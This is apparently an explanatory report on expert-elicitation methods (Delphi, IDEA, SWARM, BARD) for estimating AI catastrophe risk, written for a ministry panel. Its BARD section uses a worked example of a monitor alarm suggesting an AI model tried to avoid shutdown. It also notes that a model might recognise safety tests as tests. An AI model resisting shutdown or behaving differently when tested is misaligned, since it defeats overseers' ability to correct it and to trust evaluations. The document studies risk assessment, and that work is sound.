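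This was a hard test for Delphi in some ways. The questions were yes-or-no, so participants couldn't revise their answers slightly, as a panelist can by moving from 30% to 25%. Most participants were right from the start on eight of the ten questions, which left less room for improvement. Bolger and colleagues noted that people change their answers much more in real Delphi panels, and that an earlier study of Australian football forecasts had supported the link between low confidence and changing one's mind. They did not take their results as evidence that Delphi is useless.

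The ministry's question resembles those in both experiments. Its answer is a number, as in Dalkey's, but it depends on arguments about the future, as in the forecasting study. However, people may stick to their estimates for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Someone who won't change an estimate of the number of telephones in Africa probably half-remembers a figure, while someone who won't change an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe may have defended it in public for years. Carlsmith hardly changed his estimate after reading the superforecasters' arguments, but that does not show that he knew more than they did.

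Facilitators may not be able to identify the most knowledgeable panelists by asking them to rate themselves. Dalkey had students rate their own competence or confidence, and those with high ratings were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. Bolger and Wright warned that a panelist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. The facilitator should therefore probably not show members one another's confidence ratings, because this could bring back the deference that anonymity is supposed to prevent.

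### Delphi against simpler methods

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi panels beat statistical groups in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that met and talked in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

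These counts are encouraging, but they don't show how large the differences were. Some of the studies may also be less relevant than they look. When Graefe and Armstrong removed two that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, Delphi's record against ordinary meetings fell from five wins to three, with one loss and two ties. In their own experiment, Delphi was significantly more accurate than the statistical group on three of the ten questions. Compared with the meetings, it was significantly more accurate on two questions and never significantly less accurate. The Delphi students also had the most confidence in their group's answers.

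Dalkey described a more realistic test by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two than those of groups free to use any method. Economic forecasts are closer to the ministry's problem than almanac questions, but people forecasting next quarter's economy have plenty of past data and soon learn whether they were right.

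Rowe and Wright warned against generalising from laboratory studies, which often differ from the original Delphi concept in the panelists' expertise, the task and the kind of feedback. RAND designed the method for experts on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better than the laboratory versions. That is plausible for a panel whose members have different expertise, but the twelve wins are not evidence for it. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, added that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions.

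*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes the experimental results on Delphi-like methods as mixed. Its own participants influenced one another substantially, although they saw only summaries of the group's answers. In 2023, Bolger and colleagues wrote that laboratory evidence still did not support common advice on panel size, the form of feedback, the number of rounds or how varied a panel should be. One reason is that such tests need many participants. They calculated that a proper comparison of panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 people, because each panel counts as only one observation.

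### The 2026 study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger Delphi panel than any of these. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk from an existing catalogue, whose entries range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing their own goals.

The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. About 45% of those who stated their employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at leading AI companies.

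The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, the other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. For example, the feedback on AI systems with goals of their own included an AI-written summary of twelve comments. Some experts feared sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure, and others replied that AI systems have no real goals. 214 people (79%) completed every round.

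For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
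| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. They then estimated the same risks assuming governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The table gives the mean estimates for five of the risks.

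| Risk | No additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with these measures, no risk fell below 5%.

The 17% for conflicting goals comes closest to the ministry's question, but it is not an estimate of loss of control. On this scale, a financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic. That is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which comes two steps before existential catastrophe in his argument. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with tournament forecasts for 2030, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths and ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap probably reflects the different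 definitions, though the tournaments also had different participants.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability across the 18 risks, and they warned that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all depended on the same underlying event. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either of the first two risks in the table.

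The percentages are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A few high estimates can therefore raise a mean well above what a typical expert believes, as E's estimate did in the five-person example. Fewer than 18 risks might have reached 10% if the percentages had been medians.

Saeri and colleagues were frank about other limits:

- The panelists were specialists in AI risk, with no established record as forecasters.
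- People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.
- Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163, and people may be especially worried about their own subject.
- The harms at each level are not obviously equal. A permanent authoritarian regime may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, but both count as catastrophic.
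- A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".
- Experts may have imagined quite different policies when they read "pragmatic".

Answers to an additional question suggest that it matters whether experts rate only their own field. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, over-reliance on AI ranked eighth of 24, though it ranked twentieth by severity. The team suggested that experts may have picked well-known risks from outside their expertise, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

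### What the three rounds added

The study does not show whether any of this improved after the first round. Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings, and their supplement covers the definitions, participants, feedback and experts' comments, but they do not report how much the ratings changed between rounds. They have published their data, so someone else may be able to calculate the change.

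This is a pity because the average first-round answer would have served as the statistical group for comparison. If the mean for dangerous capabilities was 21% in September and 21.5% in November, an ordinary survey would have produced nearly the same result with a third of the work. If it started at 35%, the mean changed substantially between rounds. The comparison should include only people who answered both times, since 58 of the experts did not complete all three rounds.

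Even a large change would be hard to interpret. Experts read the news between September and November, and some would have changed their minds without the panel. A control group that answered on the same dates without seeing feedback would separate the effect of the panel from the effect of time. The questionnaire could also have reduced the change, because it filled in people's previous answers and keeping them took the least effort.

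Agreement is no better as a test. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Their article also requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself, but the supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%. They set no consensus threshold for the severity estimates, which matter most here. No one can score those estimates until 2030, and the study has no second panel using a different method to compare them with.

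The comments do suggest that the experts read one another's views. One expert quoted other participants on the difficulty of judging harm, then asked whether the question meant total harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that misjudges some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them get transplants. Its effect depends on what doctors would have used instead. A facilitator who gets such a comment after the first round can clarify the question before the final round. This is an advantage over a one-off survey, whether or not the final estimates are more accurate.

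### Using Delphi to judge a developer's safety case

Some researchers want to use Delphi panels more narrowly, to set the level of confidence in a developer's claim that a system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument for such a claim, with evidence supporting each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a safety case based on inability, meaning that the AI system is not capable of causing the harm. Its main claim was that deploying the system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This rested on the claims that the system would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

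Someone has to estimate the probability of each supporting claim. Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi panel in which language models play all the experts. They argued that other people can reproduce the panel's estimates and may be able to inspect its reasoning more easily than that of human experts. This would help a regulator who doesn't want to rely on the developer's judgment, but the panel can also repeat the same mistake in every run.

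Using language models as panelists could also cut costs. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) points out that a risk model may need hundreds of estimates, far more than anyone can get by convening one expert panel at a time. It tests language models as panelists, mainly on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and compares their estimates with those of human experts and with published benchmarks whose results are known. The benchmarks are the more informative check, because models that match the human experts could be matching their errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also uses both a human panel and a simulated one.

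Whoever sits on the panel, high overall confidence in a safety case is hard to reach because doubts about its parts accumulate. Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of the argument with seven parts, all of which had to hold, and calculated the overall confidence in two ways. The first multiplied the seven probabilities, which assumes that the parts are independent. The second added up the doubt about each part and subtracted the total from 100%.

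| Confidence in each part | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 98% | 87% | 86% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in all seven parts together, a panel has to be 99.3% confident in each one. A full safety case has many more parts, so it would require even higher confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about the future. They added that the problem might be less severe if several different arguments supported the same claim, since the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

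There is also no good way to check whether a panel can tell 98% from 99.3%. If a perfectly calibrated panel gave 99.3% to a long series of claims, only about one in 143 would be false, and no panel has a record that long on AI safety claims. Yet the overall confidence is 87% with the lower figure and 95% with the higher one, a difference that could easily determine whether a company releases a system.

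A panel is better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating probabilities. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence but thought that trying could improve the safety case. They recommended bringing in outside critics specifically to find flaws, then ranking the doubts by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. The ministry's engineer might not know whether a claim about monitoring deserves 98% or 99.3% confidence, but could tell the developer to test the system under heavy load before anyone estimates it again.

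## Open discussion: when talking improves estimates and when it does harm

Members of a Delphi panel can read one another's comments but can't immediately ask questions about them. If the ministry's engineer writes that a monitoring system fails under heavy load, an economist may want to know how heavy, and whether the developer has since fixed the fault. The engineer could answer in a minute in conversation, but rank and talkativeness would also have more influence than they do when panelists are anonymous.

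In experiments, talking greatly helped people solve puzzles whose answers they could check once they heard them. It also helped with some numerical estimates, though less reliably. The evidence from forecasting is favourable but disputed, and nobody has shown that discussion makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate.

### Two theories of what talking does

According to one theory, discussion destroys what makes averages accurate. People who influence one another start to make the same errors, which then no longer cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used a formula that holds for any set of estimates:

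Squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their average. Suppose again that five people guess 20, 30, 60, 70 and 90 when the truth is 50. After talking, they might all move halfway towards the group's average, or halfway towards the first speaker's guess of 20.

| | Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of individuals | Variance |
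|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 20, 30, 60, 70, 90 | 54 | 16 | 680 | 664 |
| Halfway to the average | 37, 42, 57, 62, 72 | 54 | 16 | 182 | 166 |
| Halfway to the first speaker | 20, 25, 40, 45, 55 | 37 | 169 | 335 | 166 |

In both cases, the spread of estimates shrinks by the same amount and individuals become more accurate on the whole. But the group's average stays the same in one case and gets much worse in the other. So even when individuals in an experiment become more accurate after a discussion, the group's combined answer may not have improved.

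According to the rival theory, people converge on the best argument rather than on the average or the first speaker's view. A member who has the right answer and can explain it may then convince everyone else, even if no one else agrees at first. Averaging can't do this, because on the ministry's panel it would give that member only a twelfth of the weight. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested whether such gains make up for the lost diversity.

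### Seeing numbers without hearing reasons

Lorenz and colleagues studied a very mild kind of influence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

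When students saw the others' estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay closer to the edge of their range. Ideally, six of the twelve estimates would fall on each side of the true value, but seeing the others' numbers reduced the count on the smaller side by about one. An official who saw only the final answers would find a narrow range and a confident group, and could easily trust the answers too much.

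This is weak evidence about discussion because the students, like a Delphi panel without comments, could not exchange reasons. Seeing only other people's numbers does not always do harm, either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends both on how far a few people dominate the exchange and on how the first estimates are distributed. In the example of five guesses above, following the first speaker made the average worse because the group's errors had nearly cancelled out, but it would have helped if the truth had been 25.

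### Puzzles and quantities

Mercier and Claidière recruited 1,958 visitors at science fairs in eleven French towns. They formed 33 groups, averaging nearly 60 people each, and gave each group one problem. People thought in silence for five minutes, then talked to those in neighbouring seats for ten, and wrote down an answer every minute.

One problem was a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Only 12% of people got this right on their own, but 84% did after discussing it. On a second puzzle, the figure rose from 41% to 91%. A majority chose the right answer in two of the 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

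The results for numerical questions were less impressive.

| Question | Right answer | Average individual error before talking | After talking | Groups whose average improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in the Empire State Building | 73 | 55 | 48 | 6 of 6 |
| Goals in the 2010 football World Cup | 145 | 96 | 52 | 2 of 4 |

Most people guessed far too few lifts, and discussion raised their guesses. On the football question, people with extreme guesses moved towards the middle. This nearly halved individual errors but did not consistently improve the groups' averages. No group stayed silent throughout, so extra thinking time may explain part of the gains, although errors on these two questions had not fallen during the silent phase.

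Mercier and Claidière also described an earlier experiment in which students who discussed a logical or mathematical problem with their neighbours improved faster than students who could only see their neighbours' answers. Hearing the reasons helped, at least for that kind of problem.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found large gains on numerical questions too. At an event in Buenos Aires, most of the 5,180 participants first answered eight questions on their own, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, before answering all eight again individually. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers.

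The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of the first estimates of all 1,400 members. A second chance to think does not explain this, because error fell by less than 3% on the questions nobody discussed. A laboratory experiment with 100 students produced similar results.

However, the advantage appeared only once there were three groups. With one or two groups of five, the agreed answers were no more accurate than the average of the members' first estimates. Discussion had made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, so any single group could be far from the correct answer. Averaging several groups cancelled some of those errors.

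This is a reason for the ministry to hold three meetings of four people instead of one meeting of twelve, with no contact between the groups until all three finish. If the groups end at 1%, 5% and 20%, the ministry also learns that the result depends heavily on who is in the group. But it should not require the members of each group to agree on an answer. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging members' revised private estimates was more accurate overall than averaging the groups' agreed answers, though this varied by question.

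The groups seem to have done more than combine numbers. Their agreed answers were more accurate than the answers that seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, would have produced from the members' first estimates. In the laboratory, students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" at 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had reached agreement. People may flatter themselves in such ratings, but the comparison with the seven rules doesn't depend on them.

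### Forecasting teams

Forecasts are closer to the ministry's problem than lifts or goals, because nobody knows the answer yet. The largest experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a US government forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

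In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25, whose members could share news and criticise one another's reasons. The table shows the Brier scores of people who had no training in probability. Mellers and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

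| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

In the first year, the teams started level with people who saw only the others' numbers, then moved ahead. This would make sense if the benefit came from sharing news and reasons, which takes time. But from the first week of the second year, the teams were ahead of the people working alone.

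These scores measure individual accuracy. The ministry needs to know whether the average of a team's forecasts is more accurate than the average from the same number of people who never talk, and the scores don't show this. The teams also received training in teamwork and judging evidence, so discussion was not the only difference.

Other researchers have disputed even the benefit to individuals. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the same two years of data with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability. Controlling for other variables largely eliminated the effects of teams and training in some models, reduced them in others and sometimes reversed them.

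*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used data on 982 people from the second and third years. Ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone, but teams made up of the previous year's best forecasters did much better. To find out whether this was just because their members were better, the researchers compared people who narrowly qualified for an elite team with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups had been almost equally accurate, but those who qualified did better the next year by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

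That is good evidence that joining an elite team made people more accurate. It is weaker evidence for discussion in general, since some of those who missed out were in ordinary teams and could also talk. The ministry can't select people by their record on AI catastrophe, but it could look for members who have forecast accurately on other subjects and explain their reasoning. Horowitz and colleagues found that more cooperative teams, and teams that discussed probabilities explicitly, tended to do better.

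### What kind of question is an AI risk argument?

Discussion helps most when listeners can recognise a better answer. Anyone can check the reasoning in the Linda problem. People guessing the number of lifts in the Empire State Building can't count them, but they can recognise a sensible reason for raising a guess, much as the chatroom groups that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues studied could correct one another's partial estimates. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. That question has no correct answer to recognise, and they drew no strong conclusions from the responses.

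An argument about AI catastrophe contains all three kinds of question. Some mistakes in it are demonstrable. If a member gives 70% to each of Carlsmith's six premises and 5% to the conclusion, a colleague can show that the premises multiply to 12%. The member must then change a number or find an error in the argument. Discussion should also be good at exposing words used in two senses and objections to claims nobody made.

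Other parts are quantities, such as how often a monitoring system misses a fault or how quickly computing costs will fall. Members can bring data to these questions, and talking will probably help if they do.

Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a trillion dollars of AI damage grows into permanent disempowerment, has the form of a numerical estimate and may one day have a known answer, but today it is more like a matter of judgment. If one member has the right probability, the others have no way to recognise it. They may follow the most fluent speaker, or nobody may change their estimate. When worried and sceptical participants debated AI risk at length in 2023, their views remained far apart. The sixth premise, about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is largely ethical, and small groups that discuss ethical problems do not usually change their minds in a consistent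 direction.

The ministry should therefore spend its meetings on definitions, logic and evidence. Members can estimate the overall risk in private, where they feel less pressure to follow whoever argued best.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, which an earlier AI risk panel used, puts a discussion between two private estimates. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, called it Delphi-like. It has four steps:

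1. **Investigate.** Members research the question separately and give a private estimate. For a probability, they give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. The bounds come first to reduce anchoring.
2. **Discuss.** Members see one another's estimates and talk about them, in person or online. A facilitator clears up ambiguous wording and asks people with high and low estimates to explain them, but does not push for agreement.
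3. **Estimate.** Everyone gives a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by taking the mean.

IDEA gives up some of Delphi's anonymity, since people who defend an estimate tend to reveal that it is theirs. But the final estimate is still private, so a junior official can stay silent when the boss says "surely no more than one per cent" and then write down 10%. IDEA also asks for lower and upper bounds around each probability. Hanea and colleagues acknowledged that such a range has no clear definition for a one-off event, and said the main reason to ask for it is to improve people's thinking about the best estimate.

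*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. The 14 questions covered topics such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and the researchers could later check the answers to 13 of them.

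Of the 44 people who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. Members also gave ranges, which the researchers adjusted to a confidence level of 80%. The typical group's ranges contained the true answer on nine of the 13 questions before the discussion and on ten afterwards, which is about as close to 80% as 13 questions allow.

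Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated that divers would see 60 starfish on each two-minute survey, but realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the estimate to 0.6, much closer to the correct answer of 0.14.

The study had no control group, so some people might have corrected themselves without any feedback. It also tested conversation less directly than the protocol's name suggests, because participants sent written comments to a facilitator, who emailed a collection to each group once a day for ten days. The results may therefore be as much evidence about a well-run Delphi panel as about talking.

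Some evidence comes from other subjects. Hanea and colleagues studied IDEA groups in the same forecasting tournament as the Good Judgment Project. They reported that members' answers were no more closely related after discussion than before, which counts against the fear that talking makes judgments less independent. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by some of the protocol's developers, reports that IDEA has helped people predict which research findings will replicate. That task is more like the ministry's than counting starfish is, because people have to judge how well the evidence supports a claim, but a replication study soon shows whether their predictions were right.

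Researchers have used IDEA for speculative questions about AI. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants proposed issues involving AI and human enhancement, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. This shows that the procedure is practical for such subjects, but it doesn't show that the second scores were better than the first.

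### Changed minds at Harvard

A discussion of AI risk can easily change people's estimates, and the organisers may take the change as a sign that the discussion worked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who had given the highest risk estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for the next 13 minutes.

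About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

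| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, and the change was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known only a little about the subject.

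People who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares thought this suggested "a sense of greater clarity", consistent with people updating their beliefs. But a sense of clarity is poor evidence of accuracy. The students in Zurich also became more confident when they saw one another's estimates, although their groups were no closer to the truth.

The event had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that the audience chose to attend and might have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the event was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

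The larger change among newcomers has at least two possible explanations. They may have had the most to learn, in which case their new estimates could be better informed. Or they may have known the fewest counterarguments, so an equally skilled sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear Soares, a sceptic or neither, and surveying everyone again some weeks later. If each audience moved towards its own speaker's view, the changes would mostly reflect which speaker people heard. If both audiences moved in the same direction, the result would be more interesting, but nobody could yet check whether that direction was right.

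## Crowdsourced analysis: groups that write an assessment together

A discussion usually leaves only some estimates and its members' memories of the arguments. In crowdsourced analysis, the group also writes down its conclusion, its evidence and the objections it considered, so that a minister who wasn't there can check them.

Users of two platforms for group analysis wrote much better-reasoned reports than people with ordinary tools did, in tests run by the platforms' developers. Some of the gain may have come from having more people work on each report. Nobody seems to have tested whether the platforms improve probability estimates on questions like AI catastrophe.

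### The CREATE programme

Both platforms came out of a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Intelligence analysts typically work alone, and their reasoning errors can be disastrous. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb et al., 2020) gives the example of the reports on weapons of mass destruction that helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The programme was called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). IARPA paid four university teams to build software that would help groups reason about such questions and explain their conclusions. Each system had to produce written reports and use at least one *structured analytic technique*, a set procedure for making reasoning explicit, such as listing rival hypotheses. IARPA wanted the quality of reasoning to improve by 0.25 standard deviations in the first phase, 0.5 in the second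 and 1 in the third.

IARPA planned for the programme to run for four and a half years from 2017, but it ended in February 2020. Wright (2020) reports in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* that only the SWARM platform went on to the second phase and that there was no third phase.

### SWARM: rival drafts and one report

The University of Melbourne built SWARM under Tim van Gelder, the philosopher who had earlier developed the argument-mapping course. In the university's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable*, van Gelder says that one analyst usually drafts an intelligence report and colleagues then comment on it, so most reports reflect the drafter's perspective. On SWARM, several members write competing reports, which the team calls "contending analyses", on the same problem.

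Wright describes how it works:

1. Members log in under animal names such as quokka46, which hide their rank. They see the problem on the left of the screen, a workspace in the middle and a chat on the right.
2. Anyone can post evidence or start a report.
3. Members comment on one another's drafts and can invite others to edit their own.
4. They rate the drafts from 0 to 100, considering completeness, correctness, logic, evidence, alternatives, clarity and format. Nobody can rate their own draft.
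5. The team edits the top-rated draft and submits it as the group's report.

*The SWARM Platform*, an account by Melbourne's Hunt Lab of its own system, says that teams range from 5 to 50 people and that a small core does most of the writing. The others find sources, review drafts and edit. This division of work would suit the ministry's panel, because an engineer with no time to write a full report could still post a test result for everyone to see.

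Van Gelder told GCN (2017), a government technology news site, that SWARM "requires ongoing disagreement" and that consensus was not the aim. But the team still submits one report, which can easily leave out an analysis that lost the vote.

*The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* (Saletta, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) examines what two teams of 17 trainee analysts wrote in SWARM's chat. The trainees worked on a fictional bombing and had to recommend whether to detain, release or watch each of four suspects. They tested the evidence by telling one another short, incomplete stories about what a suspect might have done and why. They gradually combined the plausible ones into a larger story. Nobody wrote that story out in full, but it shaped the final report.

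Comparing several stories can reveal explanations that one analyst would miss. It could also encourage the conjunction fallacy, so a panel on AI risk should write out its shared story and count the assumptions in it.

### What SWARM improved

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports the same analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on reasoning, more than five times IARPA's target for the first phase. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average SWARM report is better reasoned than 91% of the ordinary ones.

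The study measured how well people reasoned in their reports, not whether their conclusions were true. The comparison changed several things at once, including the software and the use of rival drafts, so it can't show which of them helped. The people who built SWARM also ran the study.

A secondary question was whether professional analysts reasoned better on SWARM than the general public. Van Gelder told the university that teams from the public had "produced some of the best analytical work" in testing. The average public team may still have done worse than the average professional one, and people who volunteer for such tests are probably unusually keen. But the strong work by some public teams is a reason for the ministry to consider including outsiders, especially to search for evidence.

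IARPA reports that about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities also used SWARM in April 2020 to analyse options for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. They delivered a report to the health minister after three weeks. So a large group of experts can write an assessment quickly with SWARM, though there was no comparison group using ordinary tools.

### BARD: calculating what the evidence implies

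Monash University's BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) requires more work from its users. Each member builds a *Bayesian network* before writing a report (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, *BARD*, 2020). The network has a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. When someone enters evidence, the software updates the other probabilities.

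Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm during a test, reporting that an AI model tried to avoid shutdown. Either the model did try, the monitoring system has a fault, or both are true. The network needs three nodes, one for each cause and one for the alarm. Before the test, the ministry's panel estimates a 10% chance that the model will try to avoid shutdown and a 20% chance of a fault, and treats the two as independent. It then estimates the chance of an alarm in each case.

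| Model tries to avoid shutdown? | Fault? | Probability of this case | Chance of an alarm in this case | Probability of this case with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 96% | 1.92% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 80% | 6.40% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 80% | 14.40% |
| No | No | 72% | 1% | 0.72% |
| **Total** | | 100% | | 23.44% |

The two rows in which the model tries to avoid shutdown add up to 8.32% in the last column. After an alarm, the probability that it tried is therefore 8.32 ÷ 23.44, or 35%.

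Then the engineer confirms that the monitoring system was faulty that day. Only the rows with a fault remain, so the probability falls to 1.92 ÷ (1.92 + 14.40), or 12%. This is barely above the panel's initial 10%, because the fault is enough to explain the alarm. If the engineer had ruled out a fault, the probability would have risen to 90%.

This effect is called *explaining away*, and people have trouble adjusting their probabilities for it. They also find it hard to combine pieces of evidence that share a flaw. In one of BARD's training problems, a swimmer has a 1% chance of having taken a banned drug. A positive test raises this to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. But the swimmer was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, which lowers the probability to 49%. A panel could similarly give too much weight to two safety tests of an AI model if the model can recognise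 both as tests.

A Bayesian network avoids these errors, but it can't correct the numbers people put into it. Korb and colleagues compare it to a calculator. If a sceptic starts at 1% instead of 10% in the shutdown example, the alarm raises the probability to only 5%, not 35%. Both calculations are correct, so the panel would still have to argue about the starting point.

The Delphi part of BARD is meant to help with such arguments. Members work through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing the variables, drawing the arrows, entering the probabilities, trying out scenarios and writing the report. At each step they work alone and see the others' anonymous work only after publishing their own. BARD has no fixed rounds, so members don't have to wait for a facilitator's summary. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that seeing others' answers directly may bring back some of the biases that Delphi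 is supposed to remove.

### Testing BARD

Korb and colleagues began their experiment with 256 people, randomly assigning 198 to 25 teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The participants worked on three problems over five weeks. The people working alone also received training, which included pen-and-paper methods sufficient to find the right answers.

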